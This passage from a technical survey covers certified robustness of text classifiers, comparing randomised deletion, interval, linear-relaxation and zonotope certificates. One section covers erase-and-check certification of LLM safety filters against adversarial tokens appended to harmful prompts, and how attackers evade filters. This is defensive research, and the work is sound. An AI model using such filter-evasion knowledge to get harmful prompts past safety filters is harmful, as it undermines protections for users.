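| 90% | 6 | 91.7 / 3 | 88.3 / 2 | 97.8 / 6 | 93.2 / 5 |
| 95% | 13 | 87.8 / 3 | 85.6 / 3 | 97.8 / 10 | 92.1 / 8 |
| 99% | 68 | 25.1 / 0 | 68.0 / 6 | 84.2 / 25 | 85.8 / 16 |

The median radius for emails reaches the theoretical maximum at deletion rates of 80% and 90%. The votes are nearly unanimous at those rates, so only a higher deletion rate could extend the guarantee. Film reviews are harder to certify, as they were with masking.

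Text length matters as much as the task. An AG News item has about 38 words, so a deletion rate of 99% usually leaves nothing, and the classifier has to guess among four topics. A SatNews article has about 385 words, so the same rate leaves about four, and the classifier still recognises satire from them in most cases. A rate of 90% also leaves about four words of an AG News item, but the radius there is only three, compared with 16 for SatNews at 99%.

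An attack called Clare, which can insert, replace and merge words, got one spam email past an unprotected classifier by inserting two words. The smoothed classifier labelled the altered email as spam with a certified radius of three edits. The original email is two edits away, so the certificate proves that both versions receive the same label.

Outside the certified radius, masking (RanMASK) sometimes kept higher accuracy than randomised deletion (*CERT-ED*) under attacks that can insert words. Under Clare, *CERT-ED* kept 67.9% accuracy on AG News, compared with 77.3% for RanMASK. Under BAE-I, an attack that inserts words, the figures on IMDB were 71.1% and 81.9%. Both comparisons favour RanMASK because it is slower, each attack had only ten minutes per text, and timeouts counted as failed attacks. Copies with deleted words are shorter and take less time to classify, so Clare made an average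 of 8,891 queries against *CERT-ED* on AG News but only 4,253 against RanMASK. On SatNews, every Clare attack on either defence ran out of time, so those results don't show how robust the classifiers are.

### Matching the deletion rate to the length

A fixed deletion rate leaves either too few words in short texts or needlessly many in long ones. *AdaptDel* sets the rate according to the number of words $n$:

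$$p(n) = \max\left(p_{\min},\ 1 - \frac{k}{n}\right).$$

The constant $k$ is the average number of words that should remain in a long text. With a minimum deletion rate of 90% and reviews that average 231 words, $k$ is 23. A 460-word review then loses 95% of its words, which raises its largest possible radius from about six to about 13. Reviews of average length or shorter stay at 90%.

Letting the rate vary complicates the proof, because an attacker who inserts a word also changes the deletion rate, and the copies that two texts have in common are then no longer equally likely for both. To be sound, the certificate must cover the worst case, in which the votes for the winner lie on the copies whose probability falls most. Finding this case is a version of the knapsack problem, in which one fills a bag of limited capacity with items of different weights and values. It can be solved quickly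 here because all copies that keep the same number of shared words have the same weight and value, so the program can sort them by that number and fill the bag in order. It repeats the calculation for every combination of insertions, deletions and substitutions that adds up to a given radius.

A second version, AdaptDel+, divides the training texts into groups by length. For each group, it searches for the number of words to keep that gives the largest radius while certified accuracy stays above a chosen level, which is 75% for most datasets. The table compares both versions with a fixed deletion rate of 90%. Each cell gives clean accuracy in per cent and the mean certified radius, counting misclassified texts as zero. LUN is a collection of reliable and unreliable news, and the Yelp task has five labels.

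| Dataset | Fixed rate | AdaptDel | AdaptDel+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 58.6 / 0.75 | 57.0 / 0.99 | 56.2 / 0.77 |
| IMDB | 88.3 / 2.35 | 88.0 / 2.86 | 88.1 / 2.77 |
| SpamAssassin | 97.8 / 5.03 | 97.7 / 6.25 | 96.9 / 12.35 |
| LUN | 98.2 / 4.94 | 97.9 / 5.65 | 95.1 / 10.69 |

(The table printed in *AdaptDel* labels the IMDB rows as SpamAssassin and the SpamAssassin rows as Yelp, but their accuracies match those in *CERT-ED* under the names used here.)

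The length rule alone raises the mean radius by 14% to 32%. AdaptDel+ more than doubles it on SpamAssassin and LUN but gains almost nothing on Yelp. The printed algorithm returns the radius at which the test fails, although the accompanying text describes returning the previous one. If every reported radius were one too high, the length rule alone would have no real advantage over the fixed rate on three of the four datasets. That would be odd, since the rule deletes at least as many words from every text as the fixed rate does, so the program probably returns the last radius that passes.

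Most of the improvement that *AdaptDel* reports, up to 30 orders of magnitude in the number of texts a certificate covers, comes from deleting more words overall. Adapting the deletion rate to text length contributes roughly six orders of magnitude. On SpamAssassin, the median certificate covers about $10^{73}$ texts with AdaptDel+ and $10^{39}$ with a fixed rate of 90%. The *CERT-ED* experiments include a fixed rate of 95%, which covers about $10^{67}$ with slightly higher clean accuracy (97.8% compared with 96.9%). On LUN, the fixed rate of 95% covers $10^{61}$ texts and AdaptDel+ covers $10^{67}$.

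### Limiting where the attacker can write

All these certificates allow for edits anywhere in the text. In practice an attacker may control only one part, such as a passage at the end of a chatbot prompt. A defender who knows where this part begins can add noise only to that part. Suppose only the last 20 words of a 200-word text are exposed. Deleting 90% of all the words leaves the base classifier 20 words on average, while deleting 90% of only the exposed words leaves it 182. The bound of $1 - p^r$ is the same in both cases, because it depends only on the edited words. At the extreme, the classifier can discard the exposed part. No edit there can then affect the label, so the certificate requires no vote, but the classifier will also miss anything important in that part.

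Other attackers control two kinds of input, such as an image and its text. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a certificate for safety filters that judge the two together. Certifying them separately is not enough, because a caption and a photograph can each be harmless alone but hateful in combination. The method adds Gaussian noise to the image, independently and randomly changes the words, and computes the worst case over attacks on both at once.

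For deletion noise and $r$ substituted words, with $\Delta = 1 - p^r$, their theorem reduces to a short formula. If the attacker also moves the image by an $\ell_2$ distance of $\varepsilon$, the winner's share is at least

$$(1-\Delta)\;\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{p_A - \Delta}{1-\Delta}\right) - \frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\right).$$

For example, with a vote of 95%, a deletion rate of 90% and two substituted words, $\Delta = 0.19$, so the text edits alone leave at least 76% of the vote. Moving the image by $1.3\sigma$ alone leaves at least 63%. Both together can reduce the share to 48%, so valid separate certificates for the text and the image do not imply a joint one. At $1.2\sigma$ the joint bound is 51%, which is just enough for a certificate. A cruder calculation at the same $1.2\sigma$, which first subtracts $\Delta$ and then applies the ordinary Gaussian bound to the remaining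 76%, guarantees only 31%, which is too low for a certificate.

Because a safety filter mainly has to stop attackers from disguising unsafe content as safe, Delattre and colleagues also let it flag an input whenever the share of "unsafe" votes exceeds a threshold $\tau$ well below one half. For randomised deletion with $p = 0.9$ and 99% of copies classified as "unsafe", lowering the threshold from 50% to 10% raises the certified radius from six substitutions to 20. However, the filter will then also flag harmless messages when just over a tenth of their copies are classified as unsafe, and an attacker needs to change far fewer votes to get a harmless message blocked.

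## Which models and tasks has each family been applied to?

Researchers have tested most of these methods on the same few collections of English reviews and news items, but on networks of very different sizes. The table lists the main examples. The parameter counts (how many numbers a network learns) are orders of magnitude, mostly from the comparison in *NLP Verification* (Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, 2024). "Flawed" and "in doubt" refer to the proof errors that earlier sections describe.

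| Family | Method | Model and parameters | Data | Perturbation set | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | Jia and colleagues (2019) | CNN, LSTM, attention; 10⁵ | IMDB, SNLI | synonyms for every word | deterministic |
| Intervals | Huang and colleagues (2019) | CNN; 10⁵ | SST, AG News | a few typos or synonyms | deterministic |
| Intervals | Welbl and colleagues (2020) | attention; 10⁵ | SNLI, MNLI | deletion of any words | deterministic |
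| Intervals | ARC (2021) | LSTM; 10⁵ | IMDB, SST | user-defined edits | deterministic |
| Intervals | Wang and colleagues (2023) | CNN; 10⁵ | IMDB, Yelp, SST-2 | synonyms for every word | deterministic |
| Linear relaxation | POPQORN (2019) | recurrent, LSTM; 10⁵ | CogComp QC | embedding ball | deterministic |
| Linear relaxation | Shi and colleagues (2020) | transformer; 10⁶ | SST, Yelp | ball around one or two words | deterministic |
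| Linear relaxation | GaLileo (2024) | transformer; 10⁷ | SST, Yelp | ball around up to five words | deterministic, in doubt |
| Linear relaxation | Liu and colleagues (2026) | transformer, TinyBERT; 10⁷ | SST, Yelp | ball around one word | deterministic |
| Zonotopes | Cert-RNN (2021) | recurrent, LSTM; 10⁵ | film reviews, toxic comments, web addresses | embedding ball | deterministic |
| Zonotopes | DeepT (2021) | transformer; 10⁶ | SST, Yelp | embedding ball; synonyms for every word | deterministic |
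| Smoothing | SAFER (2020) | CNN, BERT; 10⁸ | IMDB, Amazon | synonyms for every word | probabilistic |
| Smoothing | WordDP (2021) | LSTM; 10⁵ | IMDB, AG News | synonyms | probabilistic |
| Smoothing | CISS (2022) | BERT; 10⁸ | IMDB, Yelp | synonyms for every word | probabilistic |
| Smoothing | RanMASK (2023) | RoBERTa; 10⁸ | AG News, SST-2 | any *k* words | probabilistic, flawed |
| Smoothing | Self-denoising (2023) | Alpaca; 10⁹ | AG News, SST-2 | any *k* words | probabilistic, flawed |
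| Smoothing | Text-CRS (2023) | LSTM, BERT; 10⁸ | AG News, Amazon, IMDB | four word operations, one at a time | probabilistic, in doubt for some edits |
| Smoothing | CERT-ED (2024) | RoBERTa; 10⁸ | AG News, IMDB, SpamAssassin, SatNews | edit distance | probabilistic |
| Smoothing | AdaptDel (2025) | RoBERTa; 10⁸ | Yelp, IMDB, SpamAssassin, LUN | edit distance | probabilistic |
| Smoothing | CluCERT (2025) | GPT-3.5; undisclosed | SST-2, AG News, GSM8K | any *k* words of a shortened text | probabilistic, flawed |
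| Exact solver | Casadio and colleagues (2024) | feedforward; 10⁴ | R-U-A-Robot, medical questions | box around paraphrases | deterministic |

CogComp QC sorts questions by the kind of answer they ask for. MNLI resembles SNLI but draws its sentence pairs from several kinds of writing.

### Corrections to two published comparisons

Some of these entries differ from those in Casadio and colleagues' tables, which list IMDB and Yelp for RanMASK, and AG News and SST for CISS. The original papers report AG News and SST-2 for RanMASK, and IMDB and Yelp for CISS, so the tables probably swap the two entries. They also omit the malicious web addresses on which Du and colleagues tested Cert-RNN. For DeepT, the tables list only embedding balls, although the accompanying text describes it as a method against synonym replacement.

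The label "IBP" for POPQORN and for Shi and colleagues' verifier is more misleading, because both use linear relaxation. Elsewhere in the same paper, Casadio and colleagues describe POPQORN's bounds as linear and group both methods with the zonotope verifiers. They may have used "IBP" for any method that carries lower and upper bounds from layer to layer. A reader who takes the label literally might conclude that interval bounds can usefully verify a three-layer transformer, but they were nearly useless in Shi and colleagues' tests.

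The chance of a false probabilistic certificate is also higher than the typical 0.01% given in their text. The settings in their table allow 0.1% for CISS and Text-CRS, 1% for SAFER and 5% for RanMASK.

The other comparison, by Zhang and colleagues, marks interval training, POPQORN, Cert-RNN and DeepT as certifying against substitution, reordering, insertion and deletion, which is more than any of them was shown to certify. The interval row lists LSTMs and attention layers, which matches the work of Jia and colleagues, who certified only synonym substitution. POPQORN and Cert-RNN certify embedding balls, and DeepT certifies embedding balls and synonym substitution. The marks also contradict the paper's own abstract, which describes existing certificates for text as limited to synonym substitution.

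The ticks make more sense if they mark which edits these methods could represent, since a large enough embedding ball contains the result of any edit. None of the four papers shows that its verifier can certify a ball that large.

The same comparison lists these four methods as providing no certified radius, although POPQORN, Cert-RNN and DeepT all compute one. The column presumably refers to a radius that can be converted into a number of changed words.

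### Size of the models and length of the texts

In Casadio and colleagues' tables, the earlier deterministic methods handle networks with 10⁵ to 10⁶ parameters, while smoothing mostly uses models with 10⁸ to 10⁹. Deterministic methods have since reached networks about ten times larger. The largest ordinary transformer that Liu and colleagues verify has six layers, each with four 512-by-512 weight matrices for attention and two for the feedforward part, which makes about 9.4 million weights excluding word embeddings. TinyBERT has about 14 million parameters, but two thirds of them are in its embedding table. GaLileo's 12-layer transformer would have about 19 million weights excluding embeddings if its feedforward layers are as narrow as those in Liu and colleagues' model. However, GaLileo's softmax bounds may be invalid.

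That brings text verifiers roughly level with image verifiers, which can handle convolutional networks of about ten million parameters. Exact solvers are limited to much smaller networks. Huang, Wei and colleagues write that these solvers do not yet scale to transformers the size of BERT. Casadio and colleagues, who describe their work as the first to use an exact solver for text, apply it to a classifier with about 10,000 parameters. The classifier's input comes from a much larger sentence encoder, which the solver does not analyse.

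The deterministic results on larger models also cover a narrower range of input changes. Liu and colleagues let a single word's embedding vary, while Jia and colleagues certify against synonym swaps at every position of a review, on networks about a hundred times smaller. DeepT comes closest to combining larger models with broader coverage, certifying transformers of about a million parameters against synonym swaps at every word.

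Among the smoothed text classifiers in the table, the largest with a sound proof are BERT and RoBERTa, which have a little over 100 million parameters in their standard versions. The 2025 and 2026 papers have not changed this. Self-denoising used Alpaca, which has seven billion parameters, in 2023, and *CluCERT* used GPT-3.5, whose size OpenAI has not published, but both rely on an unsound correction factor. Applying the valid masking bound to Alpaca's votes would give sound certificates for a larger model, though with smaller radii.

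| Family | Largest text model | Longest texts |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | CNNs and LSTMs, 10⁵ | IMDB reviews, some with at least 284 replaceable words |
| Linear relaxation | TinyBERT, 1.4 × 10⁷ (GaLileo's may be larger) | 100 words, on CNNs and LSTMs |
| Zonotopes | DeepT's transformers, 10⁶ | probably toxic comments, with one word perturbed |
| Smoothing | RoBERTa, 10⁸ (sound); Alpaca, 7 × 10⁹ (flawed) | SatNews articles, 385 words on average |

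In Jia and colleagues' perturbation sets, each word has at most nine permitted forms, the original and eight neighbours, so a review with 10²⁷¹ versions must have at least 284 words that an attacker can replace. They do not report whether that review received a certificate.

### Mostly reviews and news

Casadio and colleagues count eleven datasets in earlier work on certified text classifiers. Six are for sentiment analysis, mainly of film, product and business reviews. Two contain sentence pairs for natural language inference, and the other three cover news topics, question types and toxic comments. Casadio and colleagues suggest that researchers chose these datasets because they are common benchmarks. Few people have a strong motive to attack a film review classifier, so results on these data are weak evidence about the attacks a real filter would face.

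They consider only the toxic comments safety-critical. The malicious web addresses in Du and colleagues' experiments are arguably safety-critical too, as are the spam, satirical news and unreliable news to which deletion methods have since been applied.

Casadio and colleagues add two chatbot tasks to these. In the first, R-U-A-Robot, the classifier must recognise when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine, a question that some proposed laws would require the chatbot to answer truthfully. The dataset has 6,800 questions and remarks, of which 2,720 are clear cases, 3,400 do not call for disclosure and 680 are ambiguous. Casadio and colleagues group the ambiguous ones with the clear cases because missing a question is worse than disclosing unnecessarily. The second task is to recognise medical questions, so that a chatbot can avoid giving dangerous advice. It uses 2,917 questions,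 of which 1,417 are medical. In both tasks, the certificate guarantees the same label for every sentence whose embedding falls inside a given region, so it covers a new paraphrase only if the encoder places it in that region.

A perturbation set that suits one task may not suit another. Replacing "good" with "best" rarely changes whether a review is favourable, but it can change whether one sentence follows from another.

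The problem is worse for GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems that *CluCERT* introduced to this field. *CluCERT*'s certificate formally allows any word to become any other word, so "Tom has three apples" can become "Tom has four apples". A correct solver should then give a different answer, so its true radius is zero on any problem whose answer depends on a number in the text. The average radius of 1.16 words that *CluCERT* reports would be undesirable even if the proof were sound. A useful certificate for this task would have to allow edits only to text that doesn't express the quantities or the relations between them.

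### Toxic comments, rankings and malware

For toxic comments, Cert-RNN guarantees that the label stays the same when one word's embedding shifts within a small radius. People trying to evade a filter often misspell insults, and the misspelt word's embedding is unlikely to fall within that radius.

Search engines need a different kind of guarantee, because an attacker wants to move a page up the results and there is no single label to protect. *Certified Robustness to Word Substitution Ranking Attack for Neural Ranking Models* (Chen Wu and colleagues, 2022) uses smoothing, which scores each document by averaging over randomly altered copies. The method certifies that word substitutions cannot move a lower-ranked document into the top $K$ results.

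The overlap argument behind SAFER shows why this can work. Suppose every copy gets a score between 0 and 1, and an attack can alter at most a share $\Delta$ of a document's copies. Its average score can then rise by at most $\Delta$. If $s_K$ is the score of the document in place $K$, a document with score $s$ stays out as long as

$$s_K - s > \Delta.$$

With $\Delta = 0.25$, a document that scores 0.50 can reach at most 0.75, so it cannot displace a tenth result that scores 0.80. The required gap is half what a classifier needs, because the attacker can edit only the lower document. The certificate does not show that the top results are relevant, and it does not cover an attacker who writes a new page.

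Malware detectors read much longer sequences. RS-Del, the deletion method that CERT-ED is based on, treats a program as a sequence of bytes and guarantees that a limited number of inserted, deleted or replaced bytes cannot change the classification. RS-Del reports a certified accuracy of 91% at an edit distance of 128 bytes. Under simple majority voting, even a unanimous vote can certify that radius only if the deletion rate $p$ satisfies $p^{128} > 0.5$, which means $p$ must exceed 99.46%. Each copy of a program one million bytes long then keeps at most about 5,400 bytes on average. The guarantee covers edits that would break the program, which no attacker would make, but it doesn't cover appending thousands of bytes, which an attacker can often do without changing how the program behaves.

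### Filters for harmful prompts

A chatbot's safety filter decides whether a prompt asks for something harmful. Attackers try to get past it by adding words or symbols, often at the end of the prompt. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Aounon Kumar and colleagues, 2023) certifies filters against such additions with the erase-and-check procedure, which belongs to none of the four families.

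To protect against up to $d$ tokens added at the end of a prompt, the program runs the filter on the full prompt and on each version with the last 1 to $d$ tokens removed. It flags the prompt if the filter flags any version. If an attacker has added $d$ tokens or fewer to the end of a harmful prompt, one version is exactly the original, so the program catches the altered prompt whenever the filter would have caught the original. The proof needs no bounds on the network and no vote, so it works for a filter of any size. Kumar and colleagues used the method with the language model Llama 2, whose smallest version has seven billion parameters, and with a much smaller classifier.

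The number of checks depends on where the attacker can add tokens. If the attacker can add 20 tokens at the end, the program needs 21 checks. If the attacker can insert tokens anywhere, the program must try erasing every combination, which takes 10,701 checks for three tokens in a 40-token prompt.

The guarantee applies only to harmful prompts. A harmless prompt is more likely to raise a false alarm, because the filter may flag a shortened version of it. For example, erasing the last words of "How do I kill a process on my computer?" leaves "How do I kill a". The certificate also covers only added tokens, so rewording the harmful request itself falls outside the perturbation set.

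## Which family certifies most on the same task, and at what cost?

Three papers compare certificates on a shared dataset and synonym list, but they cover only interval bounds and randomised smoothing. Linear relaxations and zonotopes have not been compared this way, because most of their published results are embedding radii for one or two perturbed words. Each of the three papers introduces one of the methods it compares, and the same team trained and certified the others.

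| | SAFER paper | CISS paper | Text-CRS paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team that ran all methods | Ye and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
| Base models | CNN for intervals; CNN and BERT for SAFER | CNN for intervals; BERT for SAFER and CISS | LSTM and BERT (CISS on BERT only) |
| Synonym list | words with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 | Jia and colleagues' list, without the language-model filter | same as SAFER's |
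| Test texts | 1,250 from IMDB, 6,500 from Amazon | apparently all 25,000 from IMDB; Yelp | 500 each from AG News, Amazon and IMDB |

Cosine similarity measures how closely two word vectors point in the same direction, with a maximum of 1. The next table gives certified accuracy on IMDB in per cent. The Text-CRS paper tested three noise levels, and the table shows the best of its results for each method.

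| Method and base model | SAFER paper | CISS paper | Text-CRS paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals, CNN | 79.74 | 68.60 | – |
| SAFER, CNN | 81.16 | – | – |
| SAFER, LSTM | – | – | 77.8 |
| SAFER, BERT | 87.35 | 69.20 | 86.4 |
| CISS, BERT | – | 76.45 | 84.8 |
| Text-CRS, LSTM | – | – | 84.0 |
| Text-CRS, BERT | – | – | 89.6 |

### How much of SAFER's lead comes from BERT?

With the same type of CNN, SAFER certifies 1.42 percentage points more than Jia and colleagues' interval training, or about 18 of the 1,250 reviews. The sampling error on a test set of this size is about two points either way, so the difference could be chance. Switching SAFER from the CNN to BERT adds another 6.19 points, although Ye and colleagues trained only BERT's top layer. About four fifths of SAFER's total lead therefore comes from the stronger base model. Users still benefit from that part of the lead, because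 interval bounds give no usable certificate for BERT.

On Amazon reviews, SAFER certified 24.92% of reviews, compared with 14.00% for Jia and colleagues' method and 12.36% for Huang and colleagues'. With 6,500 reviews, chance cannot plausibly explain the 11-point gap. All three figures are low, probably because there are five labels and neighbouring ratings are hard to tell apart. Ye and colleagues don't report clean accuracy for this dataset, so SAFER's lead may partly reflect a classifier that makes fewer mistakes on unaltered reviews.

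### A longer synonym list changes the order

Zhao and colleagues let the attacker replace every word, and they used Jia and colleagues' substitution list, which they describe as more complicated than SAFER's. Compared with SAFER's own test, certified accuracy was 18 points lower for SAFER with BERT and 11 points lower for the interval-trained CNN, which left the two older methods almost level on IMDB. On Yelp, SAFER certified 80.63% and the CNN 83.81%.

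If BERT helps SAFER as much on this list as on the shorter one, SAFER with a CNN would certify fewer reviews than interval bounds do. This is probably because synonyms from a longer list share fewer of their random replacements, and SAFER's certificate depends on that overlap.

CISS, which adds noise to the output of an interval-bounded encoder, certified 76.45% on IMDB and 90.58% on Yelp, which is 7.25 and 9.95 points more than SAFER. Both methods use BERT, so a larger base model cannot explain the difference, although CISS also trains an encoder and a decoder in front of BERT.

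CISS's lead over interval bounds, 7.85 points on IMDB and 6.77 on Yelp, is harder to interpret because the two methods differ in both base model and certificate. Zhao and colleagues also tried interval bounds on BERT, but the bounds were too wide to give a result. Testing CISS on a small CNN instead of BERT would have separated the two effects, but they don't report doing so.

Their interval baseline may also be weak. Wang and colleagues' ordinary interval training certified about eight points more on IMDB and five more on Yelp. If the two teams' synonym lists are equally demanding, interval training on a much smaller network with Wang and colleagues' trained embeddings also beats CISS, by 8.3 points on IMDB and 3.1 on Yelp.

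Across these papers and the original one, the certified accuracy of interval-trained CNNs on IMDB ranges from 68.60% to 79.74%, a wider gap than CISS's lead over interval bounds. Part of the variation comes from the language-model filter that Jia and colleagues apply when testing. Zhao and colleagues omit it, so their network has to withstand more variants.

Zhao and colleagues report the same figures for the SAFER baseline's accuracy under attack as for its certified accuracy, 80.63% on Yelp and 69.20% on IMDB. Both sets of figures could be real only if the attack succeeded on every correctly classified text without a certificate. More likely, they entered the same measurements twice, in which case the attack results provide no independent check of the baseline.

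### Text-CRS against SAFER and CISS

Zhang and colleagues tested SAFER and Text-CRS on the same two base models. The table gives each method's best certified accuracy (%) against synonym substitution across three noise levels.

| Dataset | SAFER, LSTM | Text-CRS, LSTM | SAFER, BERT | CISS, BERT | Text-CRS, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 86.4 | 88.8 | 92.0 | 86.8 | 92.8 |
| Amazon | 82.8 | 83.6 | 90.2 | 84.4 | 93.6 |
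| IMDB | 77.8 | 84.0 | 86.4 | 84.8 | 89.6 |

With the base model held fixed, Text-CRS leads SAFER by an average of 2.8 points. Switching from the LSTM to BERT adds an average of 6.5 points for Text-CRS and 7.2 for SAFER. As in SAFER's own test, the choice of base model matters more than the choice of certificate. The smallest leads, of 0.8 points, amount to four texts out of 500. (The Amazon figures are much higher than in SAFER's own test because this version of the task has only two labels.)

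Zhang and colleagues write that Text-CRS beats SAFER and CISS in all settings, but their results contain two exceptions. On IMDB with BERT at the highest noise level, CISS certifies 84.0% and Text-CRS 78.8%. On Amazon with the LSTM at the lowest noise level, SAFER certifies 82.8% and Text-CRS 82.6%.

SAFER's best results are also higher than CISS's on all three datasets, the reverse of what Zhao and colleagues found. Zhang and colleagues used SAFER's shorter synonym list, and they may also have counted certificates differently. They give no radius for these figures, and SAFER's certified accuracy with BERT on IMDB falls from 86.4% to 75.8% as they widen its lists of random replacements from 50 to 250 words. In Ye and colleagues' test, which required robustness to substitutions at every word, widening the lists from 50 to 100 words raised certified accuracy instead. The most likely explanation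 is that Zhang and colleagues counted a text as certified if it had any positive radius, which would put CISS at a disadvantage because its certificate covers every permitted combination of substitutions.

In a second experiment, they collected texts on which the attack TextFooler had fooled an unprotected model, then tried to certify the correct label for each altered text. On IMDB with BERT, Text-CRS succeeded for 84.4% and SAFER for 83.8%, but CISS for only 25.6%. TextFooler may have used words missing from CISS's substitution table, or the CISS baseline may not have worked properly. The results in Zhao and colleagues' paper show no comparable drop. Text-CRS's figures are also uncertain, because its formula for synonym substitution doesn't account for how the noise changes when a word changes.

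### Why most other figures cannot be ranked

Outside these three papers, results are in units that cannot be converted into one another. Shi and colleagues' linear relaxation certifies an average embedding radius of 0.072 on a three-layer Yelp model. CERT-ED has a median radius of two words on IMDB at a deletion rate of 90%. Jia and colleagues certify 74.2% of IMDB reviews.

An embedding radius depends on the scale of the embeddings. Multiplying every word vector by ten and dividing the first layer's weights by ten leaves every text's scores unchanged but makes the certified radius ten times larger. A radius therefore means little unless it is compared with the distances between words in the same model.

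Zhang and colleagues measured these distances for 65,713 words. In the LSTM's embedding space, a radius of 0.2 covers about 7% of the changes from a word to one of its three closest neighbours. In BERT's, a radius of 2 covers about 53% of changes to one of the five closest neighbours but 11% of changes to one of the 50 closest. The two radii cannot be compared directly because distances between words differ in the two spaces.

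CISS also computes a radius, but in its encoder's output space. Ye, Yin and colleagues (2023) observe in *UniT* that certified training methods for synonym substitution work either with words or in such a latent space, and that the two approaches had developed separately.

A radius in words has a clearer meaning, but only if we know which replacements are allowed and how they are counted. Text-CRS, for instance, counts steps down a ranked list of synonyms instead of words replaced, so a 50-word text can have a radius of 200, which lets the attacker replace every word with its fourth-closest synonym.

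The share of reviews certified is measured across a whole test set for one fixed perturbation set, while an average radius combines results at many perturbation sizes. Suppose one classifier has a radius of five words on each of two texts, and another has radii of zero and ten. Both average five words, but at five changed words the first has a certified accuracy of 100% and the second has 50%.

A certificate against one kind of edit sometimes implies a certificate against another. A one-character edit is at most two word edits, even if it adds or removes a space, so a certificate against any two word insertions, deletions or replacements also covers any one-character edit. In *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) certify 38.80% of AG News items against any single inserted, deleted or replaced character, and 13.93% against any two.

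At a deletion rate of 80%, CERT-ED has a median radius of two words on AG News and a clean accuracy of 93.3%. At least 46% of the items therefore have a certificate that covers every one-character edit, even if the median covers only correctly classified items. Smoothing certifies more texts here, but it requires RoBERTa and 4,000 passes per text, and its guarantee is probabilistic. The character-level method gives a deterministic guarantee after one pass through a small convolutional network.

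### What a certificate costs to compute

Jia and colleagues certified 1,000 IMDB reviews with their interval-trained CNN in five seconds, while the genetic attack on the same reviews took over three hours. Interval bounds are fast to compute because they require roughly two ordinary forward passes per text.

Interval bounds can also take a lot of compute. Huang and colleagues' simplex bounds need a pass through the first layer for every possible single edit. If an attacker can replace any character in a 250-character news item with any of 69 others, there are 17,250 such edits. Abad Rocamora and colleagues report that their method verifies a text four to seven orders of magnitude faster than existing approaches.

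Smoothing takes much more computation because the base classifier has to run on every sampled copy. The table gives the number of copies per text, including the small first sample that some methods use to pick the likely top class.

| Method | Copies per text | Passes for 1,000 texts |
|---|---|---|
| CERT-ED | 4,000 | 4 million |
| SAFER | 5,000 | 5 million |
| CISS | 30,050 | 30.05 million |
| Text-CRS | 100,100 | 100.1 million |

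The difference in running time depends on the base model as well as the number of passes. Zhao and colleagues report that certifying 25,000 IMDB reviews took about 12 hours on one Tesla V100 graphics card. That is about 29 minutes per 1,000 reviews, around 350 times as long as Jia and colleagues' five seconds, though on different hardware.

Even this figure looks too low for an ordinary BERT classifier, because it implies about 17,400 passes per second. One pass of standard BERT over 200 tokens takes roughly 34 billion arithmetic operations, so this speed would require almost 600 trillion operations per second, nearly five times the card's peak. CISS may give BERT much shorter sequences, or the 12 hours may refer to a smaller run. With 200-token inputs, processing 30,050 copies of each of 1,000 reviews would take at least 2.3 hours on that card.

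Fewer copies are often enough. Zhao and colleagues also certified with 300 copies in the main sample instead of 30,000 and at 95% confidence instead of 99.9%. Certified accuracy fell from 76.45% to 75.25% on IMDB and from 90.58% to 90.47% on Yelp.

The loss is small because the radius of a Gaussian certificate grows slowly with the number of copies sampled. If all 300 copies get the same label, that label's true share is at least 99.0% at 95% confidence, which gives a radius of $2.33\sigma$. If all 30,000 do, the share is at least 99.98% at 99.9% confidence, and the radius is $3.50\sigma$. A hundred times as many copies therefore increase the largest possible radius by only half. The extra computation matters mainly for texts that need a radius between these two values or have a close vote.

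In Zhang and colleagues' tests, extra copies helped more on IMDB than on AG News. They attribute this to long texts having more possible noisy versions. However, the confidence bound depends only on the number of copies and the observed vote, so closer votes on IMDB are a better explanation.

### Training costs

Interval methods use much of their computing time in training. Jia and colleagues found that each pass through the training data took two to four times as long as in ordinary training. Interval training also needs more passes. Ye and colleagues used 60 for the interval models and 10 for SAFER on IMDB, and 100 and 20 on Amazon. If each interval pass on IMDB also took two to four times as long, interval training would take 12 to 24 times as long as SAFER's training on the same CNN.

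A developer does interval training once, while smoothing requires thousands of forward passes for every new text. Sixty interval-training passes over IMDB's 25,000 training reviews take about as much computation as 9 to 18 million forward passes, assuming an ordinary training step takes as much as three forward passes. SAFER uses that many passes to certify 1,800 to 3,600 reviews. If a developer needs to certify a CNN's predictions on more texts than this, interval bounds take less computation overall.

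Smoothing can also complicate training when the noise is strong. To certify insertions, Zhang and colleagues trained BERT on IMDB with Gaussian noise of size 1.5, and its accuracy stayed at 50%, no better than guessing. Training it first with noise of size 0.1 and then switching to 1.5 raised accuracy to 84%.

### How many certificates may be false?

Each smoothing certificate has a permitted error rate $\alpha$, which Ye and colleagues set to 0.01. Over 1,000 reviews, the expected number of certificates that the true vote shares do not justify is therefore at most

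$$1{,}000 \times 0.01 = 10.$$

The limit is 1 for CISS and Text-CRS and 50 for RanMASK and CERT-ED. The actual number is usually much lower, because it would reach the limit only if every review fell just short of the vote needed for a certificate. A misleading sample is much less likely for a review that falls far short. An unjustified certificate can also still be true, because the classifier may be more robust than its vote shares can prove.

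At worst, these errors would inflate SAFER's certified accuracy by one percentage point on average. That is most of its 1.42-point lead over interval bounds with the same CNN, which is another reason to treat the two methods as tied.

A developer can instead ask for 99% confidence that all 1,000 certificates are justified at once. Setting $\alpha$ to 0.00001 for each review is enough, because the 1,000 error probabilities then add up to at most 0.01. SAFER certifies a review if the winner's observed lead exceeds

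$$2\Delta + 2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\alpha) + \ln C}{2n}},$$

where $\Delta$ is the share of copies an attack can alter, $C$ the number of labels and $n$ the number of copies. With two labels and 5,000 copies, the second term is 4.6 percentage points at $\alpha = 0.01$ and 7.0 at $\alpha = 0.00001$. About 11,500 copies bring it back to 4.6. A guarantee for the whole set of reviews therefore costs only 2.3 times as much as separate guarantees.

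### The four families side by side

The table combines these costs with the results of earlier sections. It does not rank zonotopes against linear relaxations on tightness, because no published test compares DeepT with the newest linear methods on the same models.

| | Intervals | Linear relaxation | Zonotopes | Smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
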